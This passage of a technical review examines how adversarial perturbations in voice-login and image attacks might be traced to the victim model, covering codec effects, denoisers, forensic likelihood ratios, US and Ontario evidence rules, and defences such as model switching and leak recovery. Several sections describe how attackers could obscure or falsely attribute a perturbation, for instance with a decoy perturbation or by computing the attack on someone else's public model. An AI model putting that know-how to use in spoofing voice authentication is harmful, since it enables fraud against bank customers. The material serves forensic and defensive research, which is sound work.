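| Speex | 93.8 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 87.9 |
| AMR | 96.8 | 15.9 | 94.8 | 24.6 | 94.2 |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 0 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 71.1 |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0 | 87.4 | 0 | 32.0 |
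| Lower sampling rate | 91.8 | 0.2 | 77.2 | 0.7 | 67.3 |
| Added noise | 89.2 | 81.2 | 89.1 | 78.5 | 95.4 |

CW attacks at the lowest confidence barely cross the decision boundary. Their perturbations are 53 decibels below the speech, and every transformation in the table defeats most of them. Perturbations from PGD and high-confidence CW attacks are about 30 decibels below the speech and often survive. Loudness alone doesn't determine whether an attack survives, though. FakeBob is about as loud as PGD but stops soon after it succeeds, and most transformations defeat it much more easily.

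Compression affects how easily investigators can recover δ, and attackers who allow for a codec may have to make δ louder. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues included constant-rate compression in computing a low-confidence CW attack, the speech-to-perturbation ratio fell from 53.0 decibels to 34.7 with MP3 and 32.7 with AAC. An attack that still works after compression may therefore be easier to attribute than a typical laboratory attack of the same kind.

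An attack that fails after compression may still leave a trace. In one set of speech attacks by Roh and colleagues, AAC compression reduced the success rate from 88 to 2 percent. They also found that, at bit rates of 96 kilobits per second or more, compression shifted the model's internal representation of the attacked speech only about 10 percent as far as the attack had. Most of the attack's effect on the representation seems to have remained, although the model no longer produced the attacker's exact words.

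These attacks altered a neural codec's internal representation instead of the waveform, so they survived Opus and MP3 much better. But the codec also left its own pattern. Random changes to the representation, made without any victim model, had about 92 percent of their energy below 4 kHz, much like the attacks. As with the vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a classifier might recognise the attacker's codec but reveal little about the victim model.

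### How much of the perturbation a denoiser can remove

Without the clean recording, investigators have to estimate δ with a denoiser, as AdvEst does. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely a network can restore the original, depending on what is known about the attack. All the attacks altered LibriSpeech audiobook recordings to stop an ECAPA-TDNN speaker model from recognising the speaker.

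Two of the attack methods, MI-FGSM and a variant called GRA, optimise each perturbation separately. The third, SSED, is a feedforward network trained to produce a perturbation in a single pass.

In the *ignorant* condition, the remover has not been trained on adversarial perturbations. In the *semi-informed* condition, it trains on pairs of clean and attacked recordings, with the attacks made by the same generator as in the test. In the *well-informed* condition, the researchers train the generator and remover together, which is possible only for a feedforward generator.

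Chen, Guo and colleagues measured success by the *scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio* (SI-SNR), which compares the speech with everything in the file that differs from the original, ignoring overall volume. They counted a recording as restored if its SI-SNR was above 50 decibels. The last column below converts the change in SI-SNR into the approximate power of the remaining error, as a percentage of the power of δ.

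| Condition and generator | SI-SNR before (dB) | SI-SNR after (dB) | Remaining error (% of δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, denoiser for ordinary noise, MI-FGSM | 31.2 | 31.3 | 99 |
| Semi-informed, MI-FGSM | 31.2 | 35.1 | 41 |
| Semi-informed, GRA | 33.3 | 36.4 | 48 |
| Semi-informed, SSED | 32.4 | 42.6 | 10 |
| Well-informed, SSED | 32.4 | 50.3 | 1.6 |

The semi-informed rows show the best denoiser for each generator. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that SSED perturbations are easier to remove because a feedforward network is easier to learn than an iterative attack. But the SSED generator in this table was trained jointly with a remover, so it learned to make perturbations that such a network could undo. When the researchers trained an SSED generator first and a remover afterwards, SI-SNR rose only from 33.2 to 36.4 decibels. That leaves an error of about 48 percent, or 88 percent if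 calculated from the mean squared error. Much of the apparent ease of removing feedforward perturbations may therefore come from the joint training.

A real attacker would not train a generator to help investigators, so the semi-informed results for MI-FGSM and GRA are the better guide to an investigation. Even those results depend on investigators already knowing how the attacker made δ, which is part of what attribution is supposed to find out. AdvEst had a similar advantage, since its denoiser learned from labelled attacks of the kinds used to test it.

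An imperfect estimate can still be useful. If 41 percent of the power of δ remains as an error unrelated to the estimate, the estimate has a correlation of about 0.77 with the true perturbation. Whether that is enough to identify the victim model depends on which details the denoiser lost. The experiments on images suggest that this loss weakens evidence of the victim model more than evidence of the attack algorithm.

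All these removers were trained on attacks against a single ECAPA-TDNN, so the study doesn't show how well they would work on attacks against another model. Investigators could train a separate denoiser for each candidate model, but each denoiser might add patterns typical of attacks on its own candidate. They would need to test every denoiser on clean recordings and on attacks against other models to see how often it produced a false match.

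Semi-informed removers trained on English improved the SI-SNR of SSED attacks by up to 11.3 decibels on Mandarin speech, compared with 10.2 on the English test set. Knowledge of the generator seems to matter more than training on similar speech.

Adding noise made the original audio harder to restore but reduced the attack's effect on the speaker model. MI-FGSM attacks raised the model's equal error rate for male speakers from 1.2 to 56.7 percent, and noise 25 decibels below the speech brought it down to 13.0 percent. The noise had about four times the power of δ but left all of δ in the file.

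### A perturbation 40 decibels below the speech

At a speech-to-perturbation ratio of 40 decibels, δ has one ten-thousandth of the power of the speech. As a defence, Chen, Guo and colleagues added noise at 25 decibels below the speech, which has about 32 times the power of δ. They also trained their denoiser for ordinary noise on recordings with background noise 28 to 36 decibels below the speech. Even at 36 decibels below, the noise has 2.5 times the power of δ.

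Noise louder than δ does not necessarily hide it. Suppose the investigators know the perturbation that a candidate model would have produced, and correlate it with the recording. If the candidate is right, the result should exceed zero by

z = √(N · P_δ / P_n)

standard deviations, where N is the number of independent samples and P_δ and P_n are the powers of the perturbation and the noise. The table uses N = 480, as in the earlier example of sign agreement over three seconds of speech. The last column gives the margin over a related model whose perturbation has a correlation of 0.9 with the right one. That margin is z · √((1 − 0.9)/2).

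| What covers δ | Power relative to δ | z for the right model | Margin over the related model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 36 dB | 2.5 | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| Noise at 25 dB | 32 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| The speech itself | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The first two rows assume that the investigators have subtracted the clean recording. With noise at 25 decibels, they could then detect the perturbation and rule out unrelated models, but not reliably distinguish between closely related ones. Without the clean recording, the speech masks δ far more than the noise does. Finding the clean recording, or estimating it well, would therefore help much more than reducing the line noise.

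The table is optimistic in assuming that investigators know the exact perturbation to look for, which they rarely do. However, its figure of 480 independent samples is a guess and may be too low. If all 48,000 samples were independent, every value of z and every margin would be ten times as large. Codec rounding at the same power should do similar damage in the bands the codec keeps, but the codec removes δ completely from the bands it discards.

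### Attackers who hide or imitate a source model

An attacker who expects an investigation might process the file to obscure the source of δ. Adding noise is a poor way to do this. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to finished attacks on speech language models. The attacks still worked with a little noise, but succeeded less and less often once the noise was about as large as the perturbation. By the formula above, noise of that power would barely hinder investigators who had the clean recording. MP3 compression also weakened these attacks.

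Choosing where to put δ may be more effective. To make their attack less noticeable, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues altered only the parts of a recording that contain speech. The attack succeeded 84 percent of the time, the same as when they altered the whole recording. An attacker can apparently leave the pauses unaltered with little loss of success, and the pauses may be where a classifier can most easily pick out δ.

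Computing δ on several models also weakens the evidence for each one. Fang and colleagues' tracing accuracy, for example, dropped when two buyers combined their copies.

To leave a false trace, an attacker has to make a different model look like the source, and could try to do so by adding a decoy perturbation computed on that model. If the decoy had ten times the power of the real perturbation and were uncorrelated with it, the sum would have a correlation of 0.95 with the decoy and 0.30 with the real one. The sum would also be about 10 decibels louder than the real perturbation alone, making it easier to hear and detect, and the decoy might disrupt the attack as noise does. *TTS-Guard* is a related precedent, since its perturbations are meant to affect one group of speaker encoders and spare another. An attacker who could choose which models to affect in this way would mislead investigators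 who run the file through every candidate and name the model it affects most.

The attacker might not need a decoy if he computed the whole attack on a public model associated with someone else. A classifier that correctly identified this model would then lead investigators to the wrong person.

The evidence on attacks designed to mislead the classifier is mostly indirect. Joshi and colleagues' 72 percent accuracy comes from attacks that did not try to mislead it. Research on defences suggests that such results can be too favourable. With constant-rate AAC compression, Chen, Zhao and colleagues' speaker system identified the right speaker in 76.4 percent of FakeBob attacks, but in only 23.1 percent when FakeBob's queries also went through the codec.

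A weak test of deception can give false reassurance. Prescott and colleagues found that neural codecs seemed to resist a standard adaptive attack, largely because the attack estimated the codec's gradient badly. A better estimate produced much higher error rates at most settings. A fair test of attribution would give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, require the attack to work after a realistic phone call, and report how often the classifier named the true model, the imitated model or neither.

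## What a victim model finding is worth as forensic evidence

Suppose a classifier identifies ECAPA-TDNN as the victim model behind the recording that fooled the bank, and the police have a suspect. The classifier's result is only about a network, so linking the suspect to the recording requires several further claims, each with its own evidence.

### From the model to a person

| Claim | What could support it |
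|---|---|
| The recording contains an adversarial perturbation | A detector with a known false alarm rate, the customer's denial that she called |
| The attacker computed the perturbation on model M | A victim classifier, or the candidate-model test if the examiner has a good copy of δ |
| The suspect had access to M | Files on his devices, download records, staff access logs |
| The suspect ran the attack | Attack code, intermediate versions of the file, the clean recording |
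| The suspect placed the call | Phone records, account records, payments |

The recording can support only the first two claims, and even the first is uncertain. On the dataset with four victim models, Joshi and colleagues' detector flagged about 91 percent of attacks and 9 percent of clean recordings, so an alarm is about ten times as likely for an attack as for clean speech. If one call in a thousand were an attack, only about 1 percent of alarms would be correct. An alarm is more likely to be correct in the fraud team's case because the customer has reported missing money.

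Forensic scientists call this kind of ladder a *hierarchy of issues*. Jackson (2013), in *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence*, treats it as vital to evaluating evidence. Its levels include the source of a trace and the activity that left it. A laboratory may be able to tell whose DNA is on a door handle but not how it got there. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence and transfer, American laboratories routinely evaluate the source of DNA but not the alleged activity. The review adds that a US working group on DNA methods considers formal reporting on activities unsuitable for American criminal courts.

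A victim model finding is lower on the ladder than a DNA match. It concerns a tool, so its value depends largely on the third claim in the table, the suspect's access to M. Thousands of people may have downloaded a public checkpoint (a file of trained parameters), while only five employees may have access to a bank's private model.

The finding can also help a suspect. If the only speaker model on his laptop is an ECAPA-TDNN and the classifier identifies the victim model as a ResNet, that is evidence that the attack was not made on that laptop.

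### Likelihood ratios from the speaker experiment

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one proposition over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first proposition is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the evidence is the classifier's prediction of the victim model, and the published confusion matrix contains the probabilities needed.

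The classifier identified ECAPA-TDNN as the victim in 92.0 percent of attacks on that network and in an average of 1.97 percent of attacks on the three ResNets, a ratio of about 47. The next table gives the same ratio for the classifier's other answers and compares each network with the alternative network that most weakens the finding.

| Network named | Ratio against an equal mix of the other three | Ratio against the closest rival |
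|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 46.8 | 31.7 (SE-ResNet34) |
| SE-ResNet34 | 6.7 | 3.1 (ResNet34) |
| ResNet34 | 4.4 | 2.3 (SE-ResNet34) |
| LightResNet34 | 5.7 | 3.3 (ResNet34) |

A ratio of 47 does not mean that the odds are 47 to 1 that the attacker used ECAPA-TDNN. Those odds also depend on how plausible that network was beforehand. The rule for combining the two is a form of Bayes' theorem:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

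If all four networks were equally plausible beforehand, the prior odds for ECAPA-TDNN would be 1 to 3. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 46.8 gives odds of 15.6 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. If other evidence had put the probability of ECAPA-TDNN at only 1 percent, the same classifier result would raise it to 32 percent.

The answer "ResNet34" is much weaker evidence. If the attacker used either ResNet34 or SE-ResNet34, and both were equally plausible beforehand, this answer raises the probability of ResNet34 from 50 to 70 percent. If SE-ResNet34 was four times as plausible beforehand, perhaps because it was downloaded more often, it remains the better guess despite the classifier's answer.

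Verbal descriptions can overstate such figures. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face images for which most examiners reported "strong support" that both showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, and the study notes that a European reporting scale reserves that phrase for far larger values. Calling a ratio of 47 "strong" would be the same mistake.

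The ratio of 47 rests on only about 93 test files that the classifier misclassified as ECAPA-TDNN. If those files are independent, sampling error alone means the true value could be between about 38 and 57. The choice of networks matters more, because the experiment attacked only one trained copy of each design. A different ECAPA-TDNN could give a quite different ratio, as could attacks recorded over a phone line.

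### A victim model outside the list

All these calculations assume that the attacker used one of the four networks. Suppose he could also have used x-vector, the older time-delay network, and that all five are equally plausible. If the classifier, which has no label for x-vector, calls a share q of the attacks on it ECAPA-TDNN, the probability that an "ECAPA-TDNN" answer is right is

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.059 + q)

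where 0.059 is the sum of the three error rates for the ResNets. With q at 2 percent, about the same as for a ResNet, the probability is 92 percent. With q at 90 percent, which is conceivable because the two designs are related, it is 49 percent. Nobody has measured q, so an examiner could not say which figure applies. Assigning some prior probability to "another model" does not solve the problem, since the sum also needs the probability of the classifier's answer under that proposition.

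More recordings from the same attacker would not help much either. If the classifier labelled three of them ECAPA-TDNN, an examiner might cube the ratio of 46.8 and report about 100,000. That would be valid only if the errors were independent, and an unlisted model that resembles ECAPA-TDNN could cause the same error in all three. If the classifier labelled 90 percent of attacks on that model ECAPA-TDNN, three such results would favour the real ECAPA-TDNN over it by a factor of only 1.07.

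### Public, leaked and private models

The likelihood ratio for a person can be much smaller than the one for a model. Suppose 10,000 people could have carried out the attack, and that the suspect would have used model M if he did it. Let f be the share of the others who would also have used M. If the classifier has the error rates found for ECAPA-TDNN, its naming of M supports the claim that the suspect is the attacker by a factor of

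0.92 / (0.92 · f + 0.0197 · (1 − f))

| Others who would have used M | Ratio if identification were perfect | Ratio with the classifier's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, for a popular public model | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 500, for a model leaked to a forum | 20 | 14 |
| 5, for a private model | 2,000 | 46 |

A better classifier would hardly strengthen the evidence if the victim model is public, because too many people have access to it. When the model is private, the classifier's errors become the limit. The ratio cannot exceed 46.8, however few people have access to M, because the classifier also attributes about 2 percent of unrelated attacks to M.

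The table is also optimistic in treating the private model as being as distinctive as ECAPA-TDNN was among three ResNets. A company is more likely to fine-tune a public model, and transfer between speech recognisers suggests that attacks on the two versions would be very hard to tell apart. If the classifier confused them as often as it confused SE-ResNet34 with ResNet34, and nearly everyone else would have used the public version, the ratio for the suspect would fall from 46 to about 2.3. So the finding that would narrow the search most is probably also the hardest to establish. However, the company has its own model's parameters, so it could apply the candidate-model test if it recovered δ well enough.

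The finding's value also depends on who the other suspects are. If the police suspect two employees who both had access to the private model, the finding fits both equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It would be far more useful for deciding between an employee and an outsider.

Tracing synthetic speech to its generator raises many of the same questions, but if a commercial service generated the voice, the company may have account and payment records that link the file to a customer. An attacker who downloads a victim model, by contrast, can run it on their own computer without leaving any record of the attack with a third party. A query-based attack, however, could leave thousands of similar login attempts in the bank's own logs.

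### Linking two attacks to one attacker

An investigator might instead want to know whether the same person made two suspicious recordings. Joshi and colleagues suggest using the attack signatures in AdvEst for this, but they only tested whether two recordings contained the same *class* of attack. The equal error rate was 5.14 percent for classes seen in training and 29.01 percent for unseen ones.

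A match at the equal-error threshold is therefore about 18 times as likely for two attacks of the same familiar class as for two of different classes. For unseen classes, the factor is about 2.4.

Inferring the attacker from the class also requires knowing how often one person uses the same class twice and how often two people happen to choose the same one. Suppose the first is 90 percent and the second 25 percent, which seems reasonable when most attackers rely on a few public toolkits. A match then favours a single attacker by a factor of 3.1 for familiar classes and 1.7 for unseen ones. A perfect classifier would raise the factor only to 3.6, because different people would still use the same attacks.

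The suggestion cannot be tested directly on the AdvEst data. One research team generated every attack with one toolkit against one victim model, so the data contain no differences between attackers. In a proper test, several people would build attacks with tools of their choice, and some of them would independently choose the same algorithm. The system would then have to match recordings made by the same attacker and separate those made by different attackers.

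Victim attribution could strengthen such a link if the two attacks shared an unusual victim model. Two people may well both choose PGD, but they are less likely to both have a copy of the same private network. The examiner would not need to name the network if its traces were distinctive enough to recognise in both recordings.

### What forensic practice asks of a method

Voice comparison, in which an examiner assesses whether two recordings contain the same speaker, has faced similar problems for decades. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), researchers, practitioners and legal specialists set out when a voice comparison system is good enough for court. Their recommendations cover systems that use statistical models to produce numerical likelihood ratios, which a victim attribution system could also do.

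The examiner first has to state two competing propositions, such as "the attacker computed the perturbation on M" and "the attacker computed it on another model from the relevant population". In voice comparison, the relevant population is the group of speakers from which the unknown speaker would have come if he were not the suspect. Here it is the set of models that a different attacker might plausibly have used. Nobody has surveyed which speaker models attackers use, so an examiner would have to justify the choice of population from download counts, published toolkits or the facts of the case.

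The system must then be tested on recordings that resemble those in the case. The speaker experiment falls well short of this standard, though Joshi and colleagues designed it for research, not for court.

| Recommendation for voice comparison | Counterpart for victim attribution | The 2024 speaker experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Test recordings reflect the conditions of the case | Targeted attacks that have passed through a phone line | Untargeted attacks, with no phone line described |
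| Test speakers do not appear in training | Test victim models do not appear in training | All four victims appear in training |
| The test includes enough speakers | The test includes enough victim models | Four models |
| The system gives calibrated likelihood ratios | The same | Accuracy and a confusion matrix |

The second row seems to rule out any classifier, since a classifier can only identify models it was trained on. Voice comparison systems avoid this problem by comparing two recordings. An examiner could similarly generate new attacks on M and compare their signatures with that of the suspicious recording. A comparison system would learn from attacks on other models what makes two signatures similar, much as the attack verification system learned to compare attack classes. It could then assess models absent from its training data, and researchers could test it on such models.

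A system is *calibrated* if a result it gives a likelihood ratio of 50, for example, really is 50 times more probable under the first proposition than under the second. A neural network's output scores often look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Morrison and colleagues recommend converting the scores into calibrated ratios with a final statistical model trained on data that reflect the case.

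They measure performance with the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*:

Cllr = ½ · [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/Λₛ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + Λ_d) ]

For victim attribution, Λₛ would be the ratios reported for the Nₛ test attacks computed on M, and Λ_d the ratios for the N_d attacks computed on other models. The first sum penalises low ratios where M was the victim, and the second penalises high ratios where it was not. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. The consensus treats 1 as the only logically justified threshold. A Cllr below 1 means the system provides some information, while a Cllr above 1 shows poor calibration.

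Cllr calculated from the published matrix is 0.27 for ECAPA-TDNN against an equal mix of the ResNets and 0.86 for ResNet34 against SE-ResNet34. Both values are optimistic because the same test files supply the ratios and the score. They also assume that the victim model is on the classifier's list. If about 30 percent of the alternative attacks came from an unlisted model that the classifier labeled ECAPA-TDNN nine times out of ten, the first value would exceed 1, and the court would be better off without the classifier.

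Morrison and colleagues warn against dismissing a ratio because it is close to 1, since several weak but independent pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. The ratio of 2.3 for ResNet34 could have some value alongside phone records and files from a laptop, if a proper validation supported it. But when the examiner cannot find or produce validation data similar enough to the case, the consensus recommendation is to stop the evaluation. That would currently seem to be the outcome in almost any real case of victim attribution in speech.

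These recommendations apply to evidence for court, not to investigative uses. The police could still use an uncertain victim model finding to decide which of several seized laptops to search first. A mistake would waste time, and the search could confirm or refute the lead.

Forensic scientists disagree about how to validate voice comparison. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) rejects the idea that only one approach is acceptable and defends competency tests for experts who analyse voices by ear and by acoustic measurement. Such tests are little help in validating victim attribution, because no human expert can be expected to hear which network produced a perturbation. The case for an automatic method has to rest on measured error rates. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* cites a US presidential advisory council's view that, without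 estimates of error rates, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless".

ISO 21043-4, Part 4 of the international standard *Forensic sciences* (June 2025), applies to every forensic discipline. It requires documented interpretation methods that suit their intended use, and recommends that relevant validation studies support them. Examiners must consider alternative propositions, and justify and record any departure from the documented method. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how to meet the standard using likelihood ratios and methods validated under casework conditions.

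ISO 21043-4 does not require interpretation when an analysis answers the question directly, as when a sufficiently selective chemical test identifies a substance. A victim classifier that confuses ResNet34 with related models in nearly half of cases is very unlikely to qualify for this exception, so an examiner would have to interpret its output under the standard.

### Evidence from AI systems in court

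In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would already apply to expert testimony that relied on a victim classifier. The rule requires sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision on scientific evidence, judges may also consider a method's known or potential error rate and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. One experiment with four networks and no published replication would be weak support for either an error rate or a claim of acceptance.

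The law is less clear if no expert testifies. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee's chair gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. A police officer who ran a recording through victim attribution software and printed the answer would be in the same position. The committee had proposed a new Rule 707 to apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence.

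In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action on the proposal for now. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The draft's explanatory note lists using a process for unintended purposes among the risks. An example would be helping to convict someone with a classifier that was built to help a speaker recognition system choose a defence against attacks.

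Progress has since been slow. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study. At a hearing on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even before these setbacks, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

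The committee treats fabricated audio and video as a separate problem. That problem seems rare in court so far, since Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had encountered a deepfake challenge. An adversarial recording need not be fabricated in that sense, because a real person may have spoken every word before an attacker added the perturbation δ. A dispute over which model was the victim would more likely concern the classifier's reliability than the recording's authenticity.

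Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals, reports that the province's new civil rules were awaiting the attorney general's approval in mid-November. The rules would require parties to disclose the AI system behind their evidence and how it was trained, but judges would still decide whether the evidence was reliable. For a victim classifier, this disclosure should include the list of candidate models, so that the other side can ask whether the attacker might have used a model that isn't on it.

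## How defenders could use knowledge of the victim model

A bank can use a detector to refuse a suspicious call, but the detector doesn't show whether the attacker computed the perturbation on a public model, a network the bank has since retired, or a stolen copy of its current one. If the fraud team knew which, it could pass the recording to a dissimilar model, replace an exposed network, look for a leak, or train the bank's model against the attacker's surrogate. Each measure requires a different kind of accuracy in identifying the model.

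| Measure | What attribution has to get right | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the recording to a dissimilar model | The family of the victim model, within seconds | The attack may fool the second model too |
| Replace an exposed model | The model or a close relative, over many attacks | Needless retraining, or an exposed model still in service |
| Find out that a private model has leaked | The private model as opposed to its public parent | A needless investigation, or a missed leak |
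| Train against the attacker's surrogate | Any model that yields similar attacks | Wasted computation and weaker protection |

The classifiers in the speech and image experiments mostly confused models of similar design. These errors matter little to a defender who wants to switch models. If the classifier predicts SE-ResNet34 when the victim was ResNet34, switching to ECAPA-TDNN still moves the defender away from the victim's design. The same kind of error can ruin a search for leaks, because the model most similar to a private model is usually the public model that the company built it from.

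### Switching to a dissimilar model

Yao and colleagues tested a defence of the first kind on images. They computed PGD attacks on their 27 versions of ResNet9 and fed the attacks to networks that differed from the source network in one or more properties.

| Properties that differ from the source | Accuracy on attacked images (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.7 |
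| Sparsity | 10.9 | 90.6 |
| Kernel size | 31.2 | 90.4 |
| Kernel size and sparsity | 34.6 | 90.1 |
| Activation function | 50.1 | 91.7 |
| Activation function and sparsity | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Kernel size and activation function | 63.3 | 91.1 |
| All three | 66.3 | 91.2 |

In the first row, the attacker has the defender's own network, so the attack is direct and always succeeds. A defender whose network already differs from the surrogate would start from a higher figure and gain less. Changing the activation function helps most and changing the sparsity helps least, so it matters less that sparsity was also the hardest property to infer.

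The 66.3 percent accuracy assumes perfect attribution, because Yao and colleagues knew the source of every attack and did not use their parser's predictions in the test. A defender without that knowledge could pick one of the 27 networks at random. They would pick the source 1 time in 27 and a network that differs from it in all three properties 8 times in 27. Weighting every row by its probability gives an accuracy of about 49 percent, so perfect attribution would add about 17 or 18 points.

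A defender could keep most of that gain with an imperfect parser. On estimated PGD perturbations, the parser correctly inferred the kernel size for 88 percent of images, the activation function for 85 percent and the sparsity for 64 percent. If its errors are independent and the defender always picks values other than the predicted ones, accuracy on attacked images would be about 62 percent.

These estimates assume that each row averages the results for all pairs of networks of that kind. In that case, every network would serve as a substitute equally often, and accuracy on clean images would be 90.7 percent in every row. The actual figures range from 90.1 to 91.8 percent, so Yao and colleagues apparently used only some of the pairs, and the estimates are rough. The averages also don't show that a defender who switches from ReLU to tanh networks loses about five percentage points of accuracy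 on clean images, from about 93 percent to 88.

A defender can run every input through several different networks without any attribution. If an attack is computed on one of three networks that have no property value in common, each of the other two would still be right about 66 percent of the time, and so would disagree with the fooled network. Rejecting every input on which the three disagree would therefore stop at least 66 percent of attacks. This would take three times the computation and cause more false alarms. If each network is right on about 91 percent of clean images, the three could disagree on up to 28 percent of those images. An attacker who guessed all three networks could also attack them together.

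The results of Nakamura and colleagues' attacks on speaker networks suggest the same thing. With perfect attribution, a defender could send each attack to whichever of the other two victim networks resisted it better, and would identify about 75 percent of speakers on average. Always using TitaNet, which none of the attacks targeted, would identify about 82 percent. Keeping the choice of network secret may therefore help a defender more than knowing which network the attacker used, at least until attackers learn of the choice.

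The bank has little need for this defence, since it can refuse the call and ask for a password. A captioning service has to transcribe whatever it receives, so it would benefit more from a second model that resists the attack.

### Noticing a leak and recovering from it

One recording attributed to a bank's private model is weak evidence that the model has leaked, but a bank that collects many attacks could track how often a classifier attributes them to its model. Suppose the classifier confuses the private model with its public parent as often as Joshi and colleagues' classifier confused SE-ResNet34 with ResNet34. It would then identify the private model as the victim in 19 percent of attacks on the parent and 60 percent of attacks on the private model. Out of 50 attacks, it would attribute about 10 to the private model if all the attackers used the parent and about 30 if they all used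 the leaked model. Without a leak, the count would typically differ from 10 by about three.

A rise from 10 to 30 would be hard to miss even though each answer is unreliable. However, the calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, and 50 files made by one person with one model may all lead to the same error. A new public model that resembles the bank's could also cause the rise. The bank should therefore check its access logs before paying for a new model.

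Replacing a speaker model is expensive partly because a voiceprint works only with the network that produced it. A bank that switched models would have to recompute its voiceprints from stored enrolment recordings or ask its customers to enrol again. The new model may still be vulnerable, because attacks computed on the old one can transfer to it.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents a system called Neo that responds to each leak of a model by deploying a new version with a filter that recognises attacks computed on the leaked versions. The filter is essential because, in tests on images, attacks succeeded 97.2 percent of the time on the leaked versions and still 86.6 percent of the time on the next version when the filter was off.

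Neo makes the versions differ by adding unrelated images to the training data. A generative network supplies a separate group of images for each label, so one version might learn to label certain traffic signs "cat" and another might label them "ship". Each version still recognises ordinary cats and ships, but the versions' losses differ away from ordinary images. A further training term makes each version represent the ordinary and added images with similar features, so that an attacker cannot easily restrict an attack to the features that all versions share.

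For an input x, the filter first takes the label y that the new version F_new gives it. It then computes

Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y) ]

where the Fⱼ are the leaked versions and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to y. A genuine input has nearly the same loss on all versions. An attack has a very low loss on the version it was optimised for and a higher one on the new version, even if it fools both. If the leaked version gives the false label a probability of 99.9 percent and the new version gives it 60 percent, Δ is 0.51. Neo rejects an input when Δ exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets from genuine inputs to obtain an acceptable rate of false alarms.

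Shan and colleagues support the filter with a proof for a simplified case, in which the loss is a squared error and both versions are linear with the same slope but intercepts that lie D apart. If the attacker has brought the loss on the leaked version below γ and the attack transfers, the loss on the new version is higher by at least

D · (D − 2√γ)

in the strictest form of the result. This bound is positive only if D is greater than 2√γ. A thorough attacker who makes γ very small therefore produces an attack that is easier to catch. An attacker could stop earlier, but the attack might then fail on the new version.

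Neo's filter detects an attack and also identifies its most likely source, which is the leaked version with the largest loss difference. This is similar to running a recording through every candidate model, but the filter compares each candidate with a reference version and uses a threshold calibrated on genuine inputs. It does not need δ or the clean input.

Shan and colleagues count how many leaks a system can survive before targeted attacks succeed on the next version more than 20 percent of the time. Neo survived 7 to 10 leaks in tests that included object recognition, face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis. The attackers had every leaked version, its filter and a tenth of the training data, and attacked all the leaked versions jointly. Attacks designed to evade Neo typically reduced the number of leaks it survived by less than one. Groups of models trained to prevent attacks from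 transferring between them could not reliably survive even one leak.

A success rate of 20 percent would be too high for a bank, since an attacker would need only five calls on average. Neo is also designed for cases where the attacker cannot easily get a similar model elsewhere, but an attacker could do so if the bank fine-tuned a public one. The owner also has to know that the model has leaked. Shan and colleagues mention forensic analysis of attacks as one way to find out, and victim attribution could help with this. To adapt the filter to voice login, the bank would have to replace the loss with the distance between the caller's embedding and the customer's voiceprint. It would measure this distance separately for each version of the model, using that version's own voiceprint.

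### Marking copies before distributing them

A vendor that sells voice login software to several banks could prepare for attribution by giving each bank a slightly different copy. In the scheme of Fang and colleagues, each copy pairs a shared classifier with its own tracer. All the tracers are the same trained network, T₀, with its outputs in a different order. Its third output might add to the score for "cat" in one copy and to the score for "ship" in another. An attacker who turns a cat into a ship will push apart a different pair of T₀'s outputs depending on which copy they attack. The orders of any two copies agree in at most one place, so no two copies use the same pair for the same two labels. The vendor can then trace the attack by finding the copy whose pair has moved furthest apart.

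This rule allows K(K − 1) copies for K labels, or 90 for the ten labels of CIFAR-10. The tracers barely reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 94.30 percent without a tracer and 94.07 percent with the largest tracer contribution used in the tracing tests.

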